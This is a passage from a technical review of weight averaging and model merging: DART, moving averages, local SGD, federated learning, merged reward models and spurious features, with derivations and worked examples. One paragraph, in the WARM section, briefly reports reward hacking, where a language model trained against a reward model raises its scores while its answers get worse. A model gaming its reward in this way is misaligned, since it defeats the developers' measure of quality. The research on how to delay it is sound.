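Merging $M$ independent branches divides this variance by $M$. Once the branches resume training, the variance in each of them after $t$ steps is

$$V_t=V\left[1-\left(1-\frac1M\right)(1-\eta h)^{2t}\right].$$

After about $1/(2\eta h)$ steps, a little over a third of the improvement remains. With $h=0.1$, that takes 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and 5,000 steps at a rate of 0.001. At a typical batch size of 128, a DART branch trains for about 6,500 steps between merges. An early improvement would therefore disappear almost immediately, while a late one could last for most of the interval.

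DART's schedule fits this account. The learning rate is about 0.037 at the first merge, 0.0017 at the fifth and nearly zero at the last, and Jain and colleagues report that most of the gains come at the end of training. However, averaging out random variation also helps less at a low learning rate because the branches vary less, so the 0.6 points gained from the last merge must come mainly from lasting differences between the branches.

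*Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx, 2024) found a similar effect in a single run, without branches. Regularly restarting SGD from the average of the weights along the run brought no benefit, because the noisy updates quickly made the model worse again.

### Flatness as a rival explanation

Jain and colleagues measured how much the loss rises when the weights of a CIFAR-100 model change slightly. For the worst change of length up to 0.25, the loss was 4.173 after ordinary training and 2.037 after DART. For random changes limited to the same length, it was 1.090 after ordinary training and 0.294 after DART. DART therefore found a much flatter region.

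Jain and colleagues also tried sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which searches directly for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. With a moving average, SAM reached 87.05%, higher than DART's 86.46%. Adding DART raised this to 87.26%, a gain of 0.21 points, compared with 0.89 without SAM. They suggest that DART adds less here because SAM already makes the loss surface smoother. If so, flatness could account for about three quarters of DART's original gain. These measurements also cannot rule out that both methods reduce memorised noise.

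Extra computation is another possible explanation for DART's results on unseen sources, because Jain and colleagues took the baseline results from earlier papers, whose methods used less computation. When they trained SWAD for longer on OfficeHome, its accuracy levelled off early, while DART gained more. Computation alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the OfficeHome results.

A direct test of the delay would be to mislabel some training images and record when DART and pooled training first fit the wrong labels. For spurious features, a similar test would measure worst-group accuracy at regular intervals during training on a dataset such as Waterbirds. The published DART experiments include neither test.

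### Averages along a single run

The lack of independent noise is also the reason Jain and colleagues give for why averages of a single run's weights do not get DART's benefit. Two common averages of this kind are stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which gives equal weight to several checkpoints from late in training, and the exponential moving average (EMA), which updates after each step:

$$\bar w(t+1)=\alpha\,\bar w(t)+(1-\alpha)\,w(t+1).$$

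With $\alpha$ close to 1, the average changes slowly and covers many steps. In both methods, SGD normally continues from its own latest weights, so averaging does not affect training.

Independence makes averaging more effective, but it is not essential. Suppose that the noise in each of $M$ models is a vector of length $s$, and that any two of these vectors have correlation $r$. The squared length of their average is

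$$s^2\left(\frac1M+\left(1-\frac1M\right)r\right).$$

For three independent branches, this is $s^2/3$. A single run can supply thousands of checkpoints with hardly any extra compute, and for that many it is about $r\,s^2$, which is smaller than $s^2/3$ whenever $r$ is below one third. If the run has already firmly memorised a noise pattern, all later checkpoints contain it and $r$ is close to 1.

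Morales-Brotons and colleagues tested exponential moving averages (EMAs) of model weights on CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 in which human annotators mislabelled about 40% of the images. At epoch 100, when the learning rate was about 0.4, the EMA of a 34-layer network reached 65.15% accuracy on correctly labelled test images, 9.65 points higher than the best model without averaging. As the learning rate fell further, the network memorised all the wrong labels, and the EMA's accuracy dropped to 55.5%. On CIFAR-10N, the corresponding version of CIFAR-10, the EMA reached 86.71%, compared with 77.69% for standard training.

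Averaging weights along a single run can therefore help a lot when the labels are noisy. Much of the benefit seems to come from the high learning rate. Morales-Brotons and colleagues found that memorisation began because the learning rate fell, not because training went on for longer. At a high rate, the random updates keep the network from fitting individual wrong labels, but they also make its current weights inaccurate. Averaging removes much of this random variation without lowering the learning rate. The study did not include DART, so it does not show that an EMA would beat DART on noisy labels.

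Timing also affects how to interpret DART's comparison with EMA. In Jain and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, adding an EMA to mixed-augmentation training raised accuracy by only 0.03 points, from 85.54% to 85.57%. Morales-Brotons and colleagues trained the same type of network on CIFAR-100 and gained 1.65 points, from 81.07% to 82.72%. They used held-out data to choose when to stop, always before three quarters of the planned epochs. At the end of a schedule that lowers the learning rate to zero, the weights barely move and the EMA is nearly identical to the latest model. If Jain and colleagues evaluated their EMA at that point, they tested it when it could improve accuracy least.

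With simple augmentations, DART reached 82.31%, slightly below the 82.72% of the well-timed EMA. This suggests that a single run can achieve much of DART's gain over simple training. The two studies differ in their training details, so the comparison does not establish that EMA is better.

The averaged models also agreed with each other more. Two separately trained 18-layer networks gave different answers on 18.84% of the CIFAR-100 test images, while the EMAs of two such networks differed on 11.69%. Averaging could increase agreement by removing patterns that a network had learned by chance, or merely by removing the random variation of the last few steps. Networks that agree more could also still rely on the same spurious feature.

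*When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping, 2025) tested single-run averages on seven tasks, including translation, speech recognition and medical imaging. It used an exponential moving average (EMA) and LAWA, which averages a rolling window of recent checkpoints. Averaged models reached a fixed target score in about 78% of the usual number of steps. Training on the whole set of tasks would take an estimated 548 GPU-hours with LAWA and 540 with an EMA, instead of 636. A window covering about 1% of training consistently worked well.

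The improvement in the best score was much smaller. Averaging helped most early on, and its advantage shrank as the learning rate fell. Throughout training, an averaged model performed about as well as a model from a run with a faster learning-rate decay. An improvement from averaging measured partway through training may therefore be one that a lower learning rate would have brought anyway. Ajroldi and colleagues still got the best results by combining averaging with a falling learning rate. They also cite earlier work in which averaging recent checkpoints notably improved the pretraining of language models.

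### Local SGD and population averaging

Local SGD is a cleaner test of merging than DART because its branches are not deliberately made different. In 2020, Lin and colleagues recommended switching from ordinary SGD to local SGD when the learning rate first drops, but a year later Ortiz and colleagues found that this could reduce accuracy on ImageNet and that switching at a later drop worked better.

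Gu and colleagues traced the disagreement to a conflict between their two conditions for a benefit. A low learning rate favours switching to local SGD late, while a long training time favours switching early. When they trained from random weights on CIFAR-10, local SGD eventually beat SGD at a learning rate of 0.32 but did worse at 3.2. Lower learning rates generally needed more steps between merges. In the earlier experiments, the gain had usually disappeared after the next drop in the learning rate, but Gu and colleagues could preserve it by increasing the number of steps between merges at that point.

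The best intervals differed greatly between datasets. The CIFAR-10 result used 750 steps between merges, or about 61 passes through the data counting all branches together, which is close to DART's 50 epochs. On ImageNet, the interval of 26 steps was only about a sixth of a pass.

Gu and colleagues reject the idea that local SGD helps only by fitting the training data less completely, because ordinary SGD with early stopping can leave an even higher training loss and still does worse on new data. This also counts against delayed memorisation as the whole explanation, since early stopping would prevent late memorisation too.

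Jolicoeur-Martineau, Gervais and colleagues (2023), in *PopulAtion Parameter Averaging (PAPA)*, replaced occasional full merges with a slow pull towards the average of all the models. In its simplest form, such a pull changes each model $w_m$ to

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,w_m+\varepsilon\,\bar w,$$

where $\bar w$ is the average and $\varepsilon$ is small. This leaves the average itself unchanged and shrinks every difference between the models by a factor of $1-\varepsilon$. Like a full merge, it therefore dilutes what only one model has learned, but it does so gradually.

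PAPA raised accuracy over independently trained models by up to 0.8 points on CIFAR-10, 1.9 on CIFAR-100 and 1.6 on ImageNet. These gains are larger than most of DART's, but PAPA's baseline is easier to beat. The comparison does not measure how well a single model would do with the whole population's computing budget.

### Federated averaging

The devices in federated averaging can differ much more than the branches in local SGD. The theorem of Huang and colleagues, described earlier, gives the clearest condition for when merging them helps. They also express it as a signal-to-noise ratio. If $\chi$ devices share a core feature, merging raises the effective ratio from $\mathrm{SNR}$ to

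$$\sqrt{\chi}\;\mathrm{SNR}.$$

With 20 devices that all share the feature, the ratio rises by a factor of about 4.5. For devices with different features, Huang and colleagues propose a weighted version in which each device's model gives more weight to devices with similar data. Their experiments on artificial and real data support this approach.

*Federated Learning from Vision-Language Foundation Models* extends this analysis to devices that train only a short prompt for a large pretrained model. After the first stage of training, the merged prompt's overlap with a useful feature is again proportional to the number of devices that have that feature, while its overlaps with irrelevant features stay bounded. The proof assumes that the pretrained model already represents each feature separately, so it covers how the prompt selects features but not how a network learns them from images.

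Both analyses assume that whatever the devices share is useful. But merging would help a spurious feature present on all 20 devices just as it helps a core feature. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Federated Learning for Feature Generalization with Convex Constraints* that features common to many devices are often spurious. They also point out that merging can distort useful features that only some devices have learned.

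Their method, FedCONST, treats large weights in the merged model as a sign that it has learned a feature well. If $G$ is one of the merged model's weight vectors, each device may change it only by an update $\Delta w$ with

$$G\cdot\Delta w=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbf 1\cdot\Delta w=0,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. Strong weights then tend to change less than weak ones. Both conditions are linear, so they still hold after the devices' updates are averaged. The method improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the conditions do not distinguish core features from spurious ones. A spurious feature that is already strong would be protected from large changes too.

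Training separately for longer can help a network learn features that exist on only some devices. Bao and colleagues observed that local SGD learned more distinguishing features than merging after every step. They then constructed a data model in which gradient descent misses some features if it merges after every step, but learns all of them if it takes several steps between merges. In another setting, they proved that a single merge at the end is enough. These results support waiting between merges because it helps the network learn useful features, not because it delays the learning of noise.

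*Understanding and Improving Model Averaging in Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examined the loss around merged models. The devices' models lay around the merged one in a common low-loss region. The merged model had a lower test loss and error than any of them, but it could still be away from the region's lowest point. After early training, its loss came mainly from the device models' errors on kinds of data they had not been trained on and from the largest distance between a device's model and the merged one.

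Zhou and colleagues therefore averaged successive merged models late in training and limited how far each device's model could move. This improved the accuracy of several existing federated methods. This result and those for DART and SWAD suggest that averaging across branches and averaging over time remove partly different errors.

Even so, when each model trains on only part of the data, merging has to make up for that disadvantage. *When Can Federated Learning Match Centralized Learning?* (2026) derives bounds on the gap between federated training and training on pooled data, and concludes that federated training necessarily generalises worse when both have equal resources. Local SGD can beat ordinary SGD in the experiments of Gu and colleagues, possibly because each branch can draw on the whole training set.

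## Why averaging independently trained models can help, and when it cannot

DART's last merge alone raised accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points. Most work on merging uses only a final merge, in which developers train several models to the end and then average their weights or outputs once. Researchers have given three explanations of why this helps. Merging may weaken whatever only some of the models have learned, cancel errors that differ between models, or spread a model's reliance over many spurious features so that no single one decides the answer. All three explanations require the models to differ, but in different ways, and they sometimes make opposite predictions.

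### What only some models learned fades

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) merged reward models in *WARM*. A reward model is a language model that scores answers, and developers use its scores to train another language model. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person or an AI system has marked the better one. These labels are noisy. In OpenAI's InstructGPT project, for example, human labellers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. The reward models in *WARM* all start from the same pretrained language model but are trained on the data in different orders and with slightly different settings.

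The theory behind WARM uses a simplified two-layer classifier. Each example contains orthogonal features $z_1,\dots,z_F$, multiplied by the label $y=\pm1$. The first layer passes feature $j$ on ($f_j=1$) or blocks it ($f_j=0$). The second layer has the weight vector $\sum_j f_j z_j$. Feature $j$ therefore adds $f_j\cdot f_j\,\lVert z_j\rVert^2$ to the output in favour of the correct label, with one factor $f_j$ from each layer.

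Let $p_j$ be the probability that a training run learns feature $j$. An ensemble of many runs averages the product of the two factors, while merging averages each factor first and then multiplies:

$$\text{ensemble: } \mathbb E[f_j^2]\,\lVert z_j\rVert^2=p_j\lVert z_j\rVert^2,\qquad \text{merged: } \mathbb E[f_j]^2\,\lVert z_j\rVert^2=p_j^2\lVert z_j\rVert^2.$$

If 90% of runs learn one feature and 10% learn another of equal length, the first counts nine times as much as the second in an ensemble and 81 times as much after merging. With $L$ layers, the merged weight would be $p_j^L$. For a small number of models, the share of models that learned the feature replaces $p_j$, so a feature that one of two models learned keeps half its weight in an ensemble and a quarter after merging.

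The algebra is correct, but it assumes that training builds both layers' response to a feature from scratch. Fine-tuning starts from a network that already detects many features. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) expands the output of a fine-tuned two-layer network in the changes to its layers. WARM borrows its simplified classifier from this paper. The expansion has a fixed part, a part proportional to the change in one layer, and a part proportional to the product of both changes. Merging and ensembling differ only in the product term. If fine-tuning only raises the last layer's weight on a feature that the pretrained network already detected, both methods reduce that feature to $p_j$. In real fine-tuned models, the effect probably lies between $p_j$ and $p_j^2$.

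The derivation also assumes unlimited training data, so it has no individual examples to memorise. To apply it to memorisation, we must treat each example's noise pattern as a feature that a run memorises with some probability. Averaging then weakens the pattern only if some runs fail to memorise it, or if different runs store it in different weights. If every run fits a wrong label in the same way, $p_j=1$ and so $p_j^2=1$, which means averaging does not weaken the pattern.

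Ramé and colleagues tested memorisation directly by swapping 25% of the training labels. They fine-tuned pairs of reward models that differed only in data order, and compared merging with ensembling:

| Data | Merged model compared with ensemble |
|---|---|
| Training pairs with swapped labels | Clearly lower accuracy, so less memorisation |
| Training pairs with correct labels | Slightly lower accuracy |
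| Held-out pairs from the same source | Similar or slightly higher accuracy |
| Pairs written by other models | Higher accuracy, by less than about two points |

This is good evidence that merging weakens memorised labels more than ensembling does, but the reduction was small. In one pair of models, accuracy on the swapped labels stayed between roughly 45% and 49% however the two were combined. A model that had memorised nothing would agree with about 23% of the swapped labels, since these models got about 77% of held-out pairs right. Merging the two models therefore removed only a few percentage points of a memorisation effect of more than 20.

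The practical results were stronger. A language model trained with merged reward models beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. The judge was a larger AI system of the kind that had labelled the training data. Training against a reward model eventually leads to reward hacking, where the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. Merging more reward models delayed this decline, and going from six to ten delayed it further but did not improve the best result.

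One would expect a delay if the merged reward model still had flaws that all its parents shared. Ramé and colleagues note that human labellers often fall back on simple criteria such as length or politeness. Every reward model trained on those labels can learn the same preference for long answers. Ramé and colleagues compare the features that survive merging with those that stay reliable across different data sources, which researchers often treat as causal. But features that recur across runs on one dataset, such as grass behind cows, need not hold in another.

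### Language models that forget different shortcuts

The fading is much clearer when the models train on different data. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to classify short film reviews as positive or negative. They planted artificial spurious features in part of the data by adding special tokens that determined the label by a simple rule, such as which of two tokens came first. Each model trained until it followed its own rule more than 95% of the time on held-out reviews.

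Accuracy on ordinary reviews held up along the straight line between two models with different rules, but the model midway between them followed neither rule. In a further experiment, two models shared one rule and each had one rule of its own. Merging them preserved the shared rule with a small drop in accuracy and mostly removed the other two.

Merging six models, each trained on a different rule, brought accuracy on all six rules close to chance. The merged model also did better on ordinary reviews than the individual models. A single model trained on all six datasets together forgot only a few of the rules, probably because each rule still predicts labels in its part of the pooled data, so learning it still improves training accuracy. Merging's advantage over pooling depends on knowing how to divide the data so that each spurious feature stays in one model's share.

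Zaman and colleagues found the same pattern with social biases. They trained one tweet classifier on data in which the author's gender was correlated with the label, and another on data in which age was. In each dataset, the other attribute was balanced. Merging the classifiers reduced the biases by up to 68% without hurting performance on the task. Merging fine-tuned language models also reduced how much personal information they leaked from their training data. An analysis of which weights mattered for each skill found that the models used similar weights for shared skills and separate weights for unshared ones, which may explain these results.

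A theoretical result from 2025 seems to contradict this. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, add the weights of two networks without dividing by two. If $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights after $t$ steps of training with weight decay of strength $\lambda$, then for an input $x$ from the first network's task

$$|f_\theta(x)-f_{\theta+\theta'}(x)|\le f_{\theta'(0)}(x)\,e^{-\lambda t}+C\varepsilon.$$

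Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest inner product between inputs from the two tasks. Weight decay removes the second network's initial weights, and the rest of its weights lie in directions that barely respond to $x$. The summed network can therefore do both tasks. The proof covers several simple kinds of network. For deep ReLU networks, it covers only the limit where inputs from the two tasks are exactly perpendicular and training continues forever.

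Dividing the summed network's weights by two would not change its decisions. In a ReLU network with $K$ layers and no constant terms, halving every weight multiplies the output by $2^{-K}$ and does not change its sign. This is the same factor as $p^L$ with $p=\tfrac12$. An unshared skill therefore still works after averaging when nothing else in the input competes with it. It is outweighed when the input also contains features that both models learned, because those keep their full weight. The film reviews contain such features, since every review has ordinary words that all the models can use. In a photograph with both a cow and some memorised pebbles, the cow is the shared feature.

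### Errors that differ cancel

In the case of Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, the argument concerns errors, whatever features cause them. It starts by treating a merged model as an approximate ensemble. Let $\bar\theta$ be the average of the weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$. For models close to $\bar\theta$,

$$f(x,\theta_m)=f(x,\bar\theta)+\nabla f(x,\bar\theta)\cdot(\theta_m-\bar\theta)+O(\Delta^2),$$

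where $\Delta$ is the largest distance of any model from the average. The differences $\theta_m-\bar\theta$ add up to zero, so averaging the outputs removes the middle term. The ensemble and the merged model then differ only by an amount of order $\Delta^2$.

Now let $\bar f(x)$ be the output that the training procedure gives on average over many runs. For the squared error, the expected error of the merged model is the average over test examples of

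$$\underbrace{(y-\bar f(x))^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\frac1M\,\text{var}(x)+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov}(x),$$

plus a locality term of order $\bar\Delta^2$, the expected value of $\Delta^2$. The variance is the average squared distance of one run's output from $\bar f(x)$. The covariance measures how far two runs deviate from $\bar f(x)$ in the same direction. For identical models it equals the variance, and averaging brings nothing.

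Making the models more diverse lowers the covariance but not the bias, which does not depend on $M$, only on the average run. Suppose every run has learned the grass feature and outputs $-1$ for a cow on a beach, where $+1$ is correct. The bias is 2 and the variance is zero, so the squared error is 4 whether we average one model or a thousand.

Suppose instead that each run independently has a one-in-three chance of relying on grass and otherwise answers $+1$. The average output is $\tfrac13$, the squared bias is $\tfrac49$ and the variance is $\tfrac89$. The expected squared error is 1.33 for one model and 0.74 for the average of three, and it approaches 0.44 as more models are averaged. The remaining error doesn't affect classification, because an output of $\tfrac13$ still means "cow".

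Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues connect the terms to two ways in which test data can differ from training data. If the inputs look different but the correct labelling rule is the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs meets sketches, the variance tends to be large. They prove a version of this for very wide networks, where the variance grows with a measure of distance between the training and test inputs. If the relation between inputs and labels changes, the bias grows. The part of the bias due to this change is

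$$\int\big(f_T(x)-f_S(x)\big)^2\,p_T(x)\,dx,$$

where $f_S$ and $f_T$ are the correct labelling functions in training and testing, $p_T$ is the distribution of test inputs, and the integral covers inputs that can occur in both. Digits whose colours predict the label in training and the opposite label in testing are an example. Weight averaging failed on these digits in their experiments, as the decomposition predicts.

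This distinction helps interpret the success of averaging on standard benchmarks. Their method, which merges many fine-tuning runs with different settings, set new best results on all the real-image collections in DomainBed, a benchmark that tests classifiers on images from a source missing from the training data. The sources in those collections differ mostly in how the images look, so a good result there is little evidence of how well averaging works on Waterbirds, where the backgrounds are misleading.

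Ramé and colleagues also dispute the view that averaging works on data from new sources because it finds flatter minima. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches for flat minima directly, does worse on such data than weight averaging. Combining the two methods helps on test data from the training source but not on data from new sources. Flatness could still explain DART's gains on CIFAR-100, where training and test images come from the same source.

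There is a trade-off between the covariance and locality terms. Longer training, higher learning rates and more varied settings make the models more diverse, but they also move their weights apart, until the merged model no longer resembles an ensemble. Ramé and colleagues limit this distance by starting every run from the same pretrained weights and keeping the settings within a mild range.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, derive a bound with a similar trade-off for models fine-tuned on different tasks. More fine-tuning steps reduce training error, but another part of the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps and to the square of the learning rate. The merged model should therefore improve at first and then get worse as fine-tuning continues. Thousands of fine-tuned image classifiers followed the predicted trends. Training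 each model until it fits every example may therefore be bad for merging, both because it takes more steps and because it gives every run time to memorise the same wrong labels.

### Relying a little on many spurious features

Lin and colleagues began by examining a model made by averaging the weights of CLIP, a pretrained image model, with those of a version fine-tuned on ImageNet. The merged model was right on many test images that the two original models both got wrong.

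A small example shows how this can happen. In the training photographs, dogs are black and stand on floors, cows are spotted and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, and another uses its shape and its fur. A brown dog on grass then gets these scores:

| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
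| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both models are wrong, but they predict different wrong classes, and averaging their outputs gives the correct class, dog. This requires at least three classes, because with only two, both wrong outputs have the same sign, and so does their average.

The theory generalises the example. There are three classes, and each feature a model has learned casts one vote. Core features always vote for the right class. Spurious features always do so on the training data, but on the test data each one independently switches, with probability $p$, to a class drawn at random from all three, so it votes for each wrong class with probability $p/3$.

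Take a model with two core and three spurious features. It is wrong if all three spurious features vote for the same wrong class, which has probability $2(p/3)^3$. If two vote for one wrong class and the third for the other, that class ties with the right one at two votes each. This has probability $6(p/3)^3$, and the model gets half of these cases wrong. Its accuracy is therefore

$$1-\frac{5p^3}{27},$$

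or 86.5% at $p=0.9$. Lin and colleagues print $1-p^3/9$, which would be 91.9%, but their own table of theoretical values has 86.5% and their simulation gave 86.6%.

Add a second model with two other core features and three other spurious ones. The pair has four reliable votes, and a wrong class can win outright only with at least five of the six spurious votes. Accuracy rises to

$$1-\frac{2p^5}{81}-\frac{17p^6}{729},$$

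which is 97.3% at $p=0.9$. The pair relies on twice as many spurious features as either model and does better, because those features rarely all fail in the same direction.

Their general theorem expresses accuracy as an increasing function of a ratio. For one model with $n_v$ core and $n_s$ spurious features, the ratio is

$$t=\frac{(1-p)\,n_s+n_v}{\sqrt{n_s}}.$$

The numerator counts the votes that reliably favour the right class, and the denominator reflects the random scatter of the other votes. Together, two such models with no features in common have the ratio $\sqrt2\,t$, because the numerator doubles while the scatter grows only by a factor of $\sqrt2$.

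The gain is smaller when the models share features. If the two small models share one core and one spurious feature, accuracy is 94.8% after merging and 94.6% for the ensemble, compared with 97.3% when they share none. A shared feature gets twice the weight of the others in the ensemble and four times the weight after merging, in line with the squaring rule in WARM. Merging does better than an ensemble when the models share enough core features relative to spurious ones. Lin and colleagues conjecture that this is usually the case, because images contain many spurious features and few core ones, but they have only preliminary evidence.

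The theorem also assumes that spurious features fail randomly and independently. Even at $p=1$, they point to a random class, whereas in a minority group they consistently point to the wrong one. The theorem therefore concerns average accuracy under random changes and gives no guarantee for the worst group. If fur, background and lighting all change together in a new region, the failures are not independent, and six spurious features may act like one.

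### How often two wrong models make a right one

The merged CLIP model averaged 63.0% accuracy on five variants of ImageNet, compared with 58.1% for the pretrained model and 53.8% for the fine-tuned one. To measure how much of this gain came from correcting errors that both parent models made, Lin and colleagues counted the images that both parents got wrong and the merged model got right, then subtracted the images that both parents got right and the merged model got wrong. The subtracted images made up about 0.5% of every dataset.

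The merged model gained 1.1 points over its better parent on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, and 2.4 points on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs. On both datasets, the net share of images where merging corrected an error made by both parents was larger than the whole gain, so the merged model must have lost accuracy on other images. These were images where exactly one parent was right and the other was too confident in its wrong answer.

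Averaging can help less when one model is much more confident than the other. Multiplying both layers of the second small model by a factor $\lambda$ makes its votes count $\lambda^2$ times as much. The first model can favour one class over another by at most five votes, so once $\lambda^2$ exceeds 5, the first model can only break the second model's ties. At $p=0.9$, the pair's accuracy then drops from 97.3% to 93.5%.

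The fine-tuned CLIP model had this problem on ImageNet-A, where its average confidence was over 70% but its accuracy was only 37%. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned it again before merging, using label smoothing and Mixup, two standard methods that discourage extreme confidence. This raised the merged model's average from 63.0% to 64.9%. The new fine-tuned model was also more accurate by itself, which could have explained the gain. But shrinking the first fine-tuned model's weights before merging helped nearly as much, so most of the gain seems to come from lower confidence.

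Lin and colleagues also varied the number of spurious features directly. They surrounded handwritten digits with 32 coloured patches. In one version, each patch had its own link between colour and label, and in the other, all the patches were the same. The table gives accuracy when the links broke with probability 0.8 in the test data.

| Number of models in the ensemble | 32 different spurious features | One spurious feature |
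|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.3% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 27.8% |
| 16 | 64.9% | 27.8% |

The networks started from different random weights and learned different subsets of the features when there were 32 to choose from. When there was only one feature, every network learned it, and an ensemble of 16 did no better than a single network. The experiment supports the idea that averaging helps when models learn different features, but it does not test this for merged weights, because the networks were small and trained from scratch and would not have merged well.

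### Three models, with different shortcuts or the same one

According to the fading argument, merging discards the features that the models do not share, while according to the spreading argument, averaging works because of those features. A calculation with three models shows when each argument applies. Each model has learned the shape of a cow, which adds 1 to the output for any photograph of a cow. Each also relies on a different spurious feature, which adds 1.5 if it points to "cow" and subtracts 1.5 if it does not. The three spurious features are grass, a fence and the watermark of a farming magazine.

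An ensemble reduces each spurious feature to a third of its original weight, and merging reduces it to a ninth if the squaring rule holds in full. Shape keeps its full weight in both cases. The table gives the outputs for photographs of cows, for which a positive output is correct.

| Photograph | Individual models | Ensemble | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Different spurious features** | | | |
| All three point to "cow" | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
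| One misleads | −0.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.17 |
| Two mislead | −0.5, −0.5, 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| All three mislead | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| **All models rely on grass** | | | |
| Grass present | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| No grass | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

If each spurious feature independently misleads on 20% of photographs, a single model is right 80% of the time. An ensemble of three models that rely on different features is right 99.2% of the time, and the merged model is always right. If all three models rely on grass, the single model, the ensemble and the merged model are each right 80% of the time. Averaging doesn't help in this case because the models make the same mistakes on the same photographs.

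Spreading explains why merging gives the right answer in the rows where one or two features mislead, and an ensemble gets those rows right too. For the photograph on which all three mislead, merging gives the right answer only because of fading, which helps only to the extent that the squaring rule holds. If fine-tuning changed only the last layer, merging would give the same −0.5 as the ensemble.

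Fading can also do harm. Suppose all three models learn grass with a weight of 1, and each learns a different part of the cow, such as the horns, legs or head, with a weight of 1.5. For a whole cow on a beach, each model outputs $1.5-1=0.5$, which is correct, and so does the ensemble. After merging, grass still subtracts 1, but the three parts together add only $3\times1.5/9=0.5$, so the output is −0.5, which is wrong even though all three models were correct. An ensemble is safer when the models have learned different core features, and merging works better when they have learned the same core features but different spurious ones.

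### Making the models differ

Models trained on the same data often learn the same simple spurious feature, so changing the random seed may not make them different enough. Some researchers therefore train the models to differ from each other.

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, trained a set of similar models together with a penalty that grows as the gradients of two models' outputs with respect to the input align. This discourages the models from being sensitive to the same parts of the input, so if one model responds to grass, the others have to fit the labels with something else. The method achieved the best results of its time on recognition tasks with biased data and on images from new sources, and the researchers later extended it to need fewer models.

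*Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) introduced D-BAT, which trains models to give the same answers on the training data but different answers on data from another distribution. For example, a grass detector and a cow detector can both fit photographs in which cows nearly always stand on grass, but they disagree about an empty meadow. In several experiments, D-BAT reduced reliance on spurious features and improved the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

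Training models to disagree finds alternatives to grass but does not identify the right one. With two classes, if two models disagree about a photograph, one is wrong, and their average follows the more confident model. That may well be the grass detector, since grass is easy to detect. Teney and colleagues therefore argue that generalising beyond the training distribution requires information that more examples of the same kind cannot provide, such as data from several environments. Lin and colleagues describe their procedure as training a diverse set of models and then selecting the best one, so the extra information is used in the selection.

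Models forced to use different features may also be hard to merge, because the penalty that lowers their covariance can push their weights apart. An ensemble avoids this problem, but using one still requires a way to decide which models to trust.
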